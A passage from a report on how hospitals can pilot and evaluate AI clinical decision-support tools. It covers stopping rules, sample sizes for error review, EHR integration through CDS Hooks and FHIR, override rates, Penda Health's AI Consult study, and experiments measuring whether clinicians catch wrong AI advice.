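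Clinicians should be able to report an incident from the screen where it happened, and the report should automatically include the output, the software version and the data the tool used. They should also report errors they caught in time. A named clinician then grades each report by possible harm and decides whether a stopping rule applies. The rules might look like this.

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
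| The tool shows one patient's data in another patient's record | Switch it off for everyone immediately |
| An error causes serious harm or nearly does | Pause until the safety committee has reviewed the cause |
| Reviewers find three serious errors in the first 100 outputs they check | Pause, fix the fault and test again |
| More than 10% of answers take over a minute | Continue, but fix the delay before adding users |

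The team can calculate how likely the third rule is to stop the pilot. If 5% of outputs contain a serious error, the chance of finding at least three serious errors in 100 outputs is 88%. If the true rate is 1%, the chance is 8%. Whoever is on duty needs the authority to apply the first rule without waiting for a meeting.

The pilot has to measure errors as well as survey whether staff like the tool. Independent clinicians should review a random sample of outputs, including ones that nobody complained about, and check what the user did with each. Suppose they review 200 outputs and find 10 serious errors, 7 of which users had corrected. The catch rate is 70%, but with only 10 errors the 95% confidence interval is about 40% to 89%. On that evidence, a hospital could not safely rely on users' review of each case to catch serious errors.

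### What DECIDE-AI asks researchers to report

DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting early, small studies in which AI advice affects real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022), in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*, developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Among other things, it asks researchers to report:

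- who the tool is for, how they recruited its users and what training they gave
- the software version, the input data, how they handled missing data and how users saw the output
- how they defined and looked for significant errors, how often these occurred, their apparent causes and whether anyone could correct them
- any harm to patients, including indirect harm
- how often users agreed with the AI, why they departed from its advice and whether it changed their minds
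- how usable the tool was and how users' performance changed with experience
- any changes to the tool during the study, with the timing, reasons and effects.

The item on agreement is especially useful for judging oversight, because a low error rate in the final decisions could mean either that the AI was accurate or that clinicians corrected it. Evans and colleagues found that DECIDE-AI was the only one of the 32 frameworks they examined that gave detailed advice on testing usability. But DECIDE-AI sets no acceptable error rate, and Vasey and colleagues warn that following it does not make a study good. They also say that a comparison group is often unnecessary at this stage.

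### A pilot in Brussels

*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an LLM assistant at Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels. The assistant searches a patient's record, answers questions and drafts notes. The hospital demonstrated it to physicians in a one-hour review session, then gave 28 senior physicians from nine specialties brief training and a month's access. They held 482 conversations with it. Eighteen used it daily, and five stopped after trying it.

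Physicians could rate each answer and give a reason. They rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%), 25 positively and 22 negatively. Omission was the most common reason for a negative rating. One complaint about an omission led the team to discover that the assistant could not find some pathology results because the hospital's data system had not indexed them correctly. A positive rating did not guarantee a correct answer, since one came with a comment that the assistant had misreported which eye muscles a surgeon had operated on.

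The hospital then opened the assistant to physicians, nurses and students. Over five months in 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it but left only 190 ratings, covering less than 1% of its answers. Griot and colleagues think the pilot's volunteers were unusually engaged and may have given more feedback because they knew they were being studied. They suggest reviewing random conversations and using other AI models to look for unsafe answers, since ratings alone cannot support long-term monitoring.

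The pilot could not show how often the assistant was wrong, because 94% of the answers went unrated and the researchers did not report an independent review of a random sample. A missing rating could mean that the answer was right, that the physician was busy or that she had not noticed a mistake. The pilot also could not give a catch rate, which requires a count of the errors that physicians missed. Griot and colleagues designed it to study feasibility and use, and deliberately did not measure patients' outcomes.

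### How many outputs are enough?

Even a careful review can miss a rare error simply because the sample is too small. If a serious error occurs in a share p of outputs, the chance of seeing none in n independent outputs is:

chance of seeing none = (1 − p)ⁿ

If an AI makes a serious error in 1% of its outputs, a pilot of 100 outputs has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding none, and a pilot of 300 has a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰).

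| True rate of serious errors | None in 100 | None in 300 | None in 1,000 | None in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 5% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 5% |

The rule of three turns this around. If reviewers find no errors in n outputs, the upper 95% confidence limit for the true rate is about 3 ÷ n. The 3 comes from setting the chance of seeing none to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

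If reviewers find no errors in 100 outputs, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, or about 1% if they find none in 300. The Brussels assistant received 20,225 messages in its first five months of hospital-wide use, so a 1% rate of serious errors would have meant about 200 of them.

In Duke's early evidence on Scout, reviewers checked 187 claims in its answers and found no fabricated content. By the rule, the upper limit on the fabrication rate is about 1.6% per claim. If an answer contains ten claims and errors are independent, up to 15% of answers could still include a fabrication. Answers can also contain other kinds of error, and Yeh and colleagues report that defects found as use expanded included wrongly summed doses.

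The rule holds only if reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 70%, they would need to check about 430 outputs rather than 300 to rule out a 1% rate with the same confidence. The outputs should also come from many patients and users, since 300 answers about five patients may repeat the same few faults.

Reviewing 300 outputs at five minutes each takes 25 hours, and reviewing 3,000 takes 250. A hospital that needs thousands of reviewed outputs should try to collect them during the silent trial, before any patient depends on the tool. It can also review more of the riskiest outputs, such as advice about blood thinners.

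### Comparing care with and without the tool

To find out whether the tool improves care, a hospital has to compare similar patients treated with and without it, ideally by assigning clinicians or wards at random. If it only compares care before and after a pilot, it could mistake the effect of a change in season or staff for the tool's effect. Comparing the two groups also takes many more patients than a pilot. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of serious harm from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group, and more if it assigned whole wards.

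Few AI tools are tested in prospective trials. Lunde (2026) examined 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by December 2025 and could link only 34 to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated outcomes such as death, illness or readmission for just three.

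## Placing AI advice in the electronic health record

AI advice that helps clinicians in one part of the electronic health record may go unread in another. Data can also be lost, outdated or late at several steps before the advice reaches a clinician, and the resulting errors can look like faults in the model.

### Following one recommendation

Suppose a doctor wants to prescribe clarithromycin, an antibiotic, for a woman with a chest infection. Her record lists simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and taking the two together can cause serious muscle damage. An LLM tool checks new prescriptions for such problems.

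The process starts when the doctor chooses a drug in the record. HL7, an organisation that sets rules for exchanging health data, publishes *CDS Hooks*, a standard that lets the EHR call outside software at set moments known as hooks. HL7's *Potential Drug-Drug Interaction (PDDI) Clinical Decision Support* uses two hooks, one when a clinician selects a drug and one when she is about to sign the order. She can still change her mind easily at the first, and the tool can check the complete order at the second.

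The EHR sends the tool the patient's identifier and the draft prescription. The tool also needs her medicines, allergies and test results, which it gets through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources). This standard divides a record into units, such as one prescription or one test result, that other software can request.

FHIR passes on whatever the record contains. If the woman stopped taking simvastatin in March and nobody updated her medication list, the tool will warn about a drug she no longer takes. Test results can be out of date too. A sample request in the CDS Hooks standard retrieves a patient's latest diabetes blood test, however old it is. A similar request for kidney function could return a two-year-old result. Developers can add a date limit, which clinicians should choose for each test.

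Missing data can be more dangerous than old data. Under CDS Hooks, the EHR sends an empty value if it finds no allergies and omits the entry if it cannot retrieve them. A badly written tool might treat both as "no allergies". HL7 requires the tool to return an error when it cannot get data it needs. Clinicians can test this by blocking access to the allergy list in a simulated record and checking that the tool gives no advice.

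The next step is the model call, where old inputs can distort predictions. In *A global log for medical AI*, Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts organ failure in an intensive care unit in Bern, Switzerland. Among patients whose circulation failed within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the last lactate test was under two hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. The model had apparently learned that doctors order more tests when they are worried. A doctor could easily mistake the falling score for a sign that the patient was improving. Earlier testing had found only a small effect because it excluded times when lactate or blood pressure data were missing.

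The tool returns its advice as a card with a summary of under 140 characters, an urgency level and a named source. HL7 recommends a response time of about half a second, which is hard for many LLMs to meet. If the card arrives after the doctor has signed the order and sent the patient to the pharmacy, she has to call the patient back. A card can also stay on the screen too long. If she switches from clarithromycin to amoxicillin, the clarithromycin warning should disappear. HL7 advises EHRs to remove old cards when the tool runs again.

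If the advice is too long for a card, the tool can open as an app inside the EHR. SMART on FHIR (SMART stands for Substitutable Medical Applications and Reusable Technologies) is a standard for launching such apps with the user's identity and the current patient already filled in. Liu and colleagues recommend it for adding a patient's history to an LLM's prompt. If the doctor opens a second chart while the app still shows the first patient, she could apply the advice to the wrong person. The app should display the patient's name and date of birth, and refresh or close when the doctor switches charts.

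The doctor can accept, override or ignore the advice. The CDS Hooks standard can report acceptances and overrides to the tool's developer, but not ignored advice. Suppose doctors accept 100 recommendations, override 300 and ignore 600. The developer will see an acceptance rate of 25%, while the true rate is 10%. A hospital that wants the true rate has to keep its own log.

### Choices for clinicians

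*Bridging the Gap* (Peek, Capurro and colleagues, 2024) lists workflow disruption and extra work among the most common barriers in the reviews it examined. Clinicians can reduce both by deciding who needs each piece of advice and when. A pharmacist may be best placed to handle a minor drug interaction, while the prescriber needs to know about a dangerous one before signing the prescription. In Bern, 16.5% of the model's alarms came in the first hour after admission, when doctors were already watching the patient closely. The hospital stopped sending doctors alerts during that hour.

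Pop-ups should show only advice that could prevent serious harm and is usually right. Less urgent advice can go in a side panel, although some clinicians will never open it.

The card should also make its evidence easy to check. CDS Hooks requires a label for the source of the guidance, but the hospital should ask for a link from each fact about the patient to its entry in the record. The card itself should show the entry's date ("simvastatin, last prescribed 3 March"), because busy doctors may not open the link.

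One-click acceptance saves time, but it also makes bad advice easy to accept. Under CDS Hooks, one button can carry several changes, and clicking it selects them all, so a doctor who means only to pause simvastatin could also order a blood test. One click is reasonable for a repeat test, but a change of drug or dose should open as a draft order for the doctor to read and sign. The standard also lets the EHR apply changes without asking anyone, so clinicians should restrict these to administrative details.

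Refusing advice should be as quick as accepting it. Clinicians could choose from a short list of reasons, such as "the record is out of date", "the advice is wrong", "the advice does not suit this patient" and "I will do this later", with space for a comment. The hospital should fix the data when clinicians choose the first reason, and examine the model or prompt when they choose the second.

### What override rates show

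Most of the evidence comes from older systems that use fixed rules to warn about drugs. Clinicians override an estimated 80% of drug-interaction alerts, according to *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025). At a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, doctors overrode 92% of the 7,098 such alerts counted in one year, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023).

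A high override rate can reflect good judgement. In the earlier sepsis example, 95 of the tool's 135 alerts were false, so a clinician who judged every alert correctly would override about 70% of the alerts. Tired staff who dismissed 70% at random would have the same override rate, but they would dismiss about 28 of the 40 correct alerts.

To tell these situations apart, someone has to check the overrides against the patients' charts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) reviewed 23 studies, most of which included this check. Depending on the study, reviewers judged 63% to 100% of allergy alert overrides appropriate, and 0% to 95% of drug interaction overrides. Each study set its own criteria, which may explain some of the spread.

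*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns of alert fatigue, in which clinicians who have seen too many false alarms may override alerts out of habit and miss the ones that matter. The remedy may be fewer alerts, since telling staff to concentrate doesn't reduce the number of false ones.

The patient's history also affects how clinicians respond to alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined warnings about painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of some of these drugs. Clinicians overrode 60% of alerts when the patient's record already included such a painkiller, but 4% of the others. They may have reasoned that the patient had tolerated the drug before, which is relevant but does not rule out later harm.

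The recorded reasons for overriding are often hard to interpret. In Medina, the two most common, "will monitor as recommended" and "will adjust the dose as recommended", together made up 60%. These doctors may have followed the advice even though the system counted each response as an override. The 2020 review also found "medication list out of date" among the reasons, and some doctors overrode dose alerts because the record lacked the patient's weight.

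An override can also look reasonable at first and turn out to be wrong. Noori and colleagues examined alerts for one patient with tetanus in Vietnam. Clinicians confirmed 8 alerts as correct, and another 20 were false alarms. Clinicians dismissed or were unsure about 5 more that came in the six hours before the disease reached its most severe stage.

### AI Consult at Penda Health

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have completed three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's LLM tool, AI Consult, checks their work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* describes how Penda designed and tested the tool.

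In the first version, released in 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. In the second version, OpenAI's GPT-4o runs in the background and rates each key part of the record, such as the notes, diagnosis or medicines, when the clinician finishes it and moves on.

| Rating | Meaning | What the clinician sees |
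|---|---|---|
| Green | No concern | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell, which she can open or ignore |
| Red | Possible danger | A pop-up, which she must acknowledge before continuing |

The clinician can keep her original decision even after a red rating. One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her find an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed.

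Clinicians' feedback and testing changed the design. Penda first planned to run the tool when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Early versions had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Acknowledging one red alert could also trigger another check of the unfinished note, causing a series of needless pop-ups.

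The team adjusted the ratings by changing the examples in the prompt. Missing vital signs still triggered a red alert, but the team relaxed the rules on missing patient history because clinicians could not realistically record every detail the model flagged as missing. The team also stopped the tool from recommending tests that the clinics did not offer, and engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

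These changes did not immediately lead clinicians to act on the alerts. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", meaning that they ended with at least one part of the record still rated red. In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower for clinicians who could see the alerts than for a comparison group whose alerts stayed hidden. Penda then appointed experienced users at each clinic to coach colleagues, and showed clinicians how their rates compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the comparison group.

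Using the left-in-red rate as a target is risky because it rewards agreement with the AI whether or not the AI is right. When independent physicians reviewed the records, they found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits where the diagnosis was left in red and 21% where it was left in green. The red ratings were therefore informative, but the physicians found no error in more than half of those diagnoses. The ratings did not help identify errors in the choice of tests, which the physicians found in 29% of visits left in red and 31% of those left in green. A clinician who cleared every red alert would probably change some decisions that were already right.

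### The 39,849-visit study

Penda and OpenAI studied the rollout at 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each clinic. After some clinicians left, 57 remained with the tool and 49 without it. The paper reports a total of 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579.

The error rates come from a much smaller sample of 5,666 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of these visits without knowing which group each came from. The main results cover only the period from March onward, after Penda began its coaching.

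| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

In February, before the coaching, the reductions were only 6% for diagnosis and 4% for treatment, and neither was statistically significant. The coaching may explain the improvement, but the tool was also becoming faster and more reliable.

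The study reports that one visit in 18 avoided a diagnostic error and one in 14 avoided a treatment error. Together with the relative reductions, these figures imply that, by the physicians' standard, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29% with the tool in use, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%.

That standard was not very consistent, with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29 when two physicians rated whether the same visit contained an error. Random disagreement usually makes differences between groups look smaller, so it probably does not explain the improvement, but it makes the absolute error rates uncertain.

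Fuller notes are a more serious concern, because the physicians saw only what clinicians had typed. By the end of the study, the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it, so some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, could reflect fuller records of the same care. Clinicians with the tool also spent longer on each visit, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

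During the study, the share of visits with an initial red rating fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but stayed at 45% to 50% in the comparison group. The researchers conclude that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes, but the clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid a pop-up.

OpenAI made the model, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Many of the paper's authors came from Penda, which developed the tool. Random allocation and blinded rating offer some protection against bias, but the result needs independent confirmation. A network with less experience of digital tools might also see a smaller benefit. Patients' reports of recovery did not differ significantly between the groups. A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki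 and colleagues, 2026), found no significant reduction in treatment failure.

The study measured how well an AI helps clinicians correct their own errors, but not how often the AI's errors were caught.

### The oversight log

To calculate a catch rate, the hospital needs to record each case from before the AI gives its advice until the final decision. The log for the clarithromycin prescription might look like this.

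| Entry | Invented example | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Initial judgement | Clarithromycin for seven days | Whether the advice changed the decision |
| AI output and version | "Pause simvastatin", with the model and prompt versions | Which version gave wrong advice |
| Final decision | Clarithromycin, simvastatin not paused | Whether wrong advice affected care |
| Reason for disagreement | Patient stopped simvastatin in March | Whether the data or the model was at fault |

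Suppose the AI gives wrong advice in 100 cases and the final decision matches it in 30, so the catch rate is 70%. If clinicians had made the same mistake in 18 of those 30 cases before seeing the advice, the advice misled them in only 12. The hospital cannot separate these two groups unless the record includes the clinicians' initial judgements.

AI Consult records the clinician's own judgement almost automatically because clinicians write their notes and orders before the tool checks them. When a tool would otherwise give its advice first, the hospital has to ask clinicians for their judgement before they see the advice, at least in a sample of cases.

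Noori and colleagues propose a more detailed log called MedLog. It has nine fields for each use of a model, covering the time, the model version, the user, the patient, the inputs, the model's intermediate steps, the output, the outcome and any feedback. No field is specifically for the clinician's initial judgement, so a hospital that adopts MedLog should add one.

The log should keep the data the model received, or a link to that exact version, because the record will change. If someone removes simvastatin from the medication list, a reviewer who opens the list a month later may wonder why the tool mentioned it.

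The log should also show whether the advice appeared on the screen and whether anyone acknowledged it. Early in the Penda rollout, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after AI Consult generated several red alerts, including advice to give oxygen. Red alerts were not yet reliably visible, and the system did not record acknowledgements, so investigators could not tell whether the clinician had seen the alerts.

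The hospital needs to log every model call, including those that produce no alert, or it will have no record of the cases the tool missed. The log does not show whether the tool or the clinician was right, so clinicians still have to review a random sample of entries, as in the pilot.

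## Whether clinicians catch AI errors in experiments

In an experiment, unlike in live care, the researchers know the right answers in advance. They give clinicians advice that is right in some cases and wrong in others, then count how often they accept the wrong advice.

### Measuring reliance

In the most informative design, clinicians decide each case twice, before and after seeing the AI's advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) used this two-stage format to test ways to improve people's use of LLM advice. Each case falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the first decision was right and whether the AI's advice was right.

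| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right at first | Both have the right answer | She should keep her answer |
| Clinician wrong at first | She should adopt the AI's answer | Neither has the right answer |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) cover the cases where only one of them is right. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) credits both measures to Schemmer and colleagues, who defined them in 2023:

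RAIR = wrong answers the clinician changed to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where she was wrong and the AI right

RSR = right answers the clinician kept ÷ all cases where she was right and the AI wrong

A doctor who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and one who always ignores it has the reverse. Good use of advice needs both figures to be high.

The catch rate differs from RSR because it covers all wrong AI outputs, including those where the clinician was also wrong at first. Suppose an AI recommends the wrong dose for 20 patients. The doctor had already chosen the right dose for 12 of them and keeps it for 9. She had made the same mistake as the AI for the other 8, and she notices it for 1 of them. Her RSR is 9 ÷ 12 = 75%, but her catch rate is 10 ÷ 20 = 50%.

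Many experiments record only the final decision, so researchers can calculate a catch rate from them but not RAIR or RSR. Researchers also haven't agreed on one measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the field, describes three main approaches to measurement and finds little research on whether they are valid across different kinds of work.

### Wrong advice about images

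In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard code for how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

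| Radiologists | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups did almost equally well. When they were wrong, the inexperienced radiologists were right on about 2 of the 12 mammograms and the very experienced on 5 or 6. A hospital that tested its staff only with correct suggestions would miss this difference.

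These figures probably exaggerate the harm. The study compared mammograms with right and wrong AI suggestions rather than readings with and without AI, so radiologists might have misjudged some of the 12 mammograms anyway. The errors also include cases where a radiologist rejected the AI's category but chose another wrong one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, adds that the readings had no consequences for patients.

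An AI can also mislead radiologists by failing to flag a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the UK's breast screening service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. But the same readers did better without AI, so the difficulty of seeing these cancers doesn't fully explain the drop. Case review is least suited to catching this kind of error.

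### Whether explanations expose a bad model

An explanation of the AI's reasoning might help clinicians notice its errors. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians had a patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the patient's breathing to fail.

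Each clinician judged two cases without AI and six with it. The researchers deliberately biased some of the AI's predictions, for example by having it rate pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the AI. For the model biased by age, the heatmap highlighted features such as low bone density, which are useless for diagnosing pneumonia.

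Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives their accuracy with each kind of help.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased AI | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased AI lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, or about one extra wrong assessment in every nine. The heatmap showed the AI relying on the wrong part of the image, but it reduced this loss by only 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

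The result raises doubts about rules that rely on clinicians to review the basis of a recommendation, as the FDA's fourth criterion does. But a heatmap is a weak explanation because it shows where the model found something, not what it found or why that matters. Two-thirds of the participants also did not know that patients' characteristics could bias an AI, so they had little reason to look for such bias. A plain sentence such as "this patient's age raised the score most" might have worked better, but the experiment did not test one.

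The loss was much smaller than in the mammogram experiment, possibly because these clinicians had other evidence to compare with the AI's answer. The scoring and the kinds of error also differed, so the two results do not show that one group was more careful.

### Errors in drafted messages

For an LLM that drafts messages, the clinician has to spot a fault inside a text that is mostly fine. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review 18 AI drafts and edit them before "sending" them to fictional patients. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors in four of the drafts:

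- a misspelt medicine name
- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- no recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and at least 13 missed each error. Only one physician corrected all four drafts, and only five noticed the problem with the child's message, the most dangerous of the four. Yet 90% said afterwards that they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought them safe to use.

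Between 35% and 45% of the physicians (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft but left the error in, perhaps while improving the tone or adding a sentence. A hospital that counts edited drafts as checked would therefore overestimate how often its clinicians catch errors.

All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the experiment did not measure how many would have missed the clot or the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies, though some probably would have. The average also depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose, because there were only four and they were as different as a misspelt drug name and a missed emergency.

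### Flawed diagnoses and trained physicians

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them and use other resources.

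The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to two equal groups. One group received unaltered recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

The physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9%, while those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians given flawed advice also chose the right leading diagnosis less often (76.1% compared with 90.5%).

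The average understates the effect in the cases with errors, which were only half of the total. If the flawed advice did not affect the other half, the gap in the altered cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. Some physicians therefore never used the recommendations, and the effect on those who did was probably larger still.

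### Is it automation bias or just wrong information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, object that Qazi and colleagues found the ordinary effect of wrong information, not automation bias. A false laboratory result or a colleague's mistaken opinion would also make a doctor's diagnosis worse.

Sánchez cites an experiment that gave physicians the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels, which is some direct evidence that physicians do not defer to AI more than to human experts.

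Qazi and colleagues' trial is also open to this objection. Its registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), describes two groups that both had GPT-4o and no group without it. The difference between the groups therefore combines the harm of getting wrong advice with the loss of right advice. Suppose doctors working alone get 60 of 100 cases right, and good advice raises that to 85. A second group that received bad advice and ignored all of it would still get 60 right, so the groups would differ by 25 points even though nobody had followed a wrong recommendation.

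A separate trial in Pakistan suggests that losing correct advice could have an effect that large. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* compared physicians who had an LLM with physicians who had only conventional resources, all of whom had been trained to use LLMs. Those with the LLM scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted gap of 27.5 points. This is close to the 28 points estimated above for the altered cases, so the loss of correct advice could in principle explain all of Qazi and colleagues' result.

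The match may be a coincidence, since the participants and cases differed, but because of it the trial cannot show whether physicians did worse with flawed advice than they would have with none. The trial also did not measure how closely physicians scrutinized the advice, for instance by recording whether they checked a recommendation against another source before accepting it, so "automation bias" is only one possible explanation of the result.

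The objection is less reassuring to a hospital. Hospitals that use case review assume that a trained physician who is free to reject the AI's advice will notice serious errors in it, but these physicians often did not make up for them. The cause matters more when the hospital chooses a remedy. Reminders that AI can be wrong might help if clinicians trust machines too much, but if they cannot tell good advice from bad, they need a quicker way to check it.

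To separate harm from lost help, researchers have to record what each clinician thought before seeing the advice.

### Advice with cited sources

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did record it. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then gives an LLM's answer with the passages it used. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they:

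1. chose an answer alone
2. saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, and rated whether each passage supported that answer
3. kept or changed their own answer.

CORA ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open model from Meta, and made all of its errors without the researchers planting any. The published counts for the 736 decisions give this breakdown.

| Physician at first | CORA | Decisions | Physician right at the end |
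|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |
| Total | | 736 | 608 |

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse. When physicians were wrong at first and CORA was right, they switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 cases (RAIR 64.3%). When they were right at first and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 31 of 48 cases (RSR 64.6%). The physicians were therefore not just deferring to CORA, which would have given a high RAIR and an RSR near zero. But they gave up 17 right answers after seeing wrong advice. A lack of good advice cannot explain those errors, because the physicians had already answered correctly without it.

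When CORA was wrong, the physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of 92 decisions, or 34%. That is far below the RSR because in 44 of those decisions the physician had also started with a wrong answer, and none of the 44 ended up right. Some physicians may have rejected CORA's wrong answer but kept a different wrong one, which would hardly have helped the patient.

The 44 shared errors are 6.0% of all decisions. If CORA and the physicians had made errors independently, they would both have been wrong on about 3.7%. CORA was wrong on 20% of the answers that physicians got wrong and on 9% of those they got right. Amoei and colleagues' paired-error audit tests for this pattern.

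Chanda and colleagues caution that a second look might improve answers even without an AI. Physicians corrected none of the 44 errors they shared with CORA, which suggests that this effect was small, although CORA's wrong answer may have discouraged them from thinking again. A second look could also do harm, as in six decisions where the physician dropped a right answer that CORA had agreed with.

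The most worrying result concerns the citations.

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's right answer (RAIR) | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong (RSR) |
|---|---|---|
| None supports CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| At least one supports it | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

Physicians almost always resisted a wrong answer when they saw no support for it, but when they thought a citation supported it, they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 decisions. A passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct, and the physicians often did not notice the difference. They thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer in 46 of the 92 decisions where it was wrong.

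It was still reasonable for them to pay attention to the citations, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation and on 65.8% of the others. Citations were a good guide on average, but they were unreliable in the cases where a safeguard was needed.

The results do not prove that the citations caused the physicians to change their minds. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, and physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have read the passage generously. The groups are also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% figure runs from 17% to 53%.

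The physicians also had more help with checking than a busy clinic would offer. They had to rate every passage before continuing, and an LLM had highlighted the relevant sentences. They could not see which guideline or textbook a passage came from, and a respected name might have made a wrong answer more persuasive. It is also unclear whether clinicians would open the sources at all, since physicians in Ben Shitrit and colleagues' study rated answers highly even when the cited papers did not exist.

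### When advice does more harm than good

Chanda and colleagues' counts can be used to estimate when such a tool stops helping. Advice rescued 110 of 171 wrong answers (64.3%) and spoiled 17 of 48 right ones (35.4%). Let W be the number of cases where the clinician is wrong and the AI right, and R the number where she is right and the AI wrong. If those rates hold:

net gain in right answers = 0.643 × W − 0.354 × R

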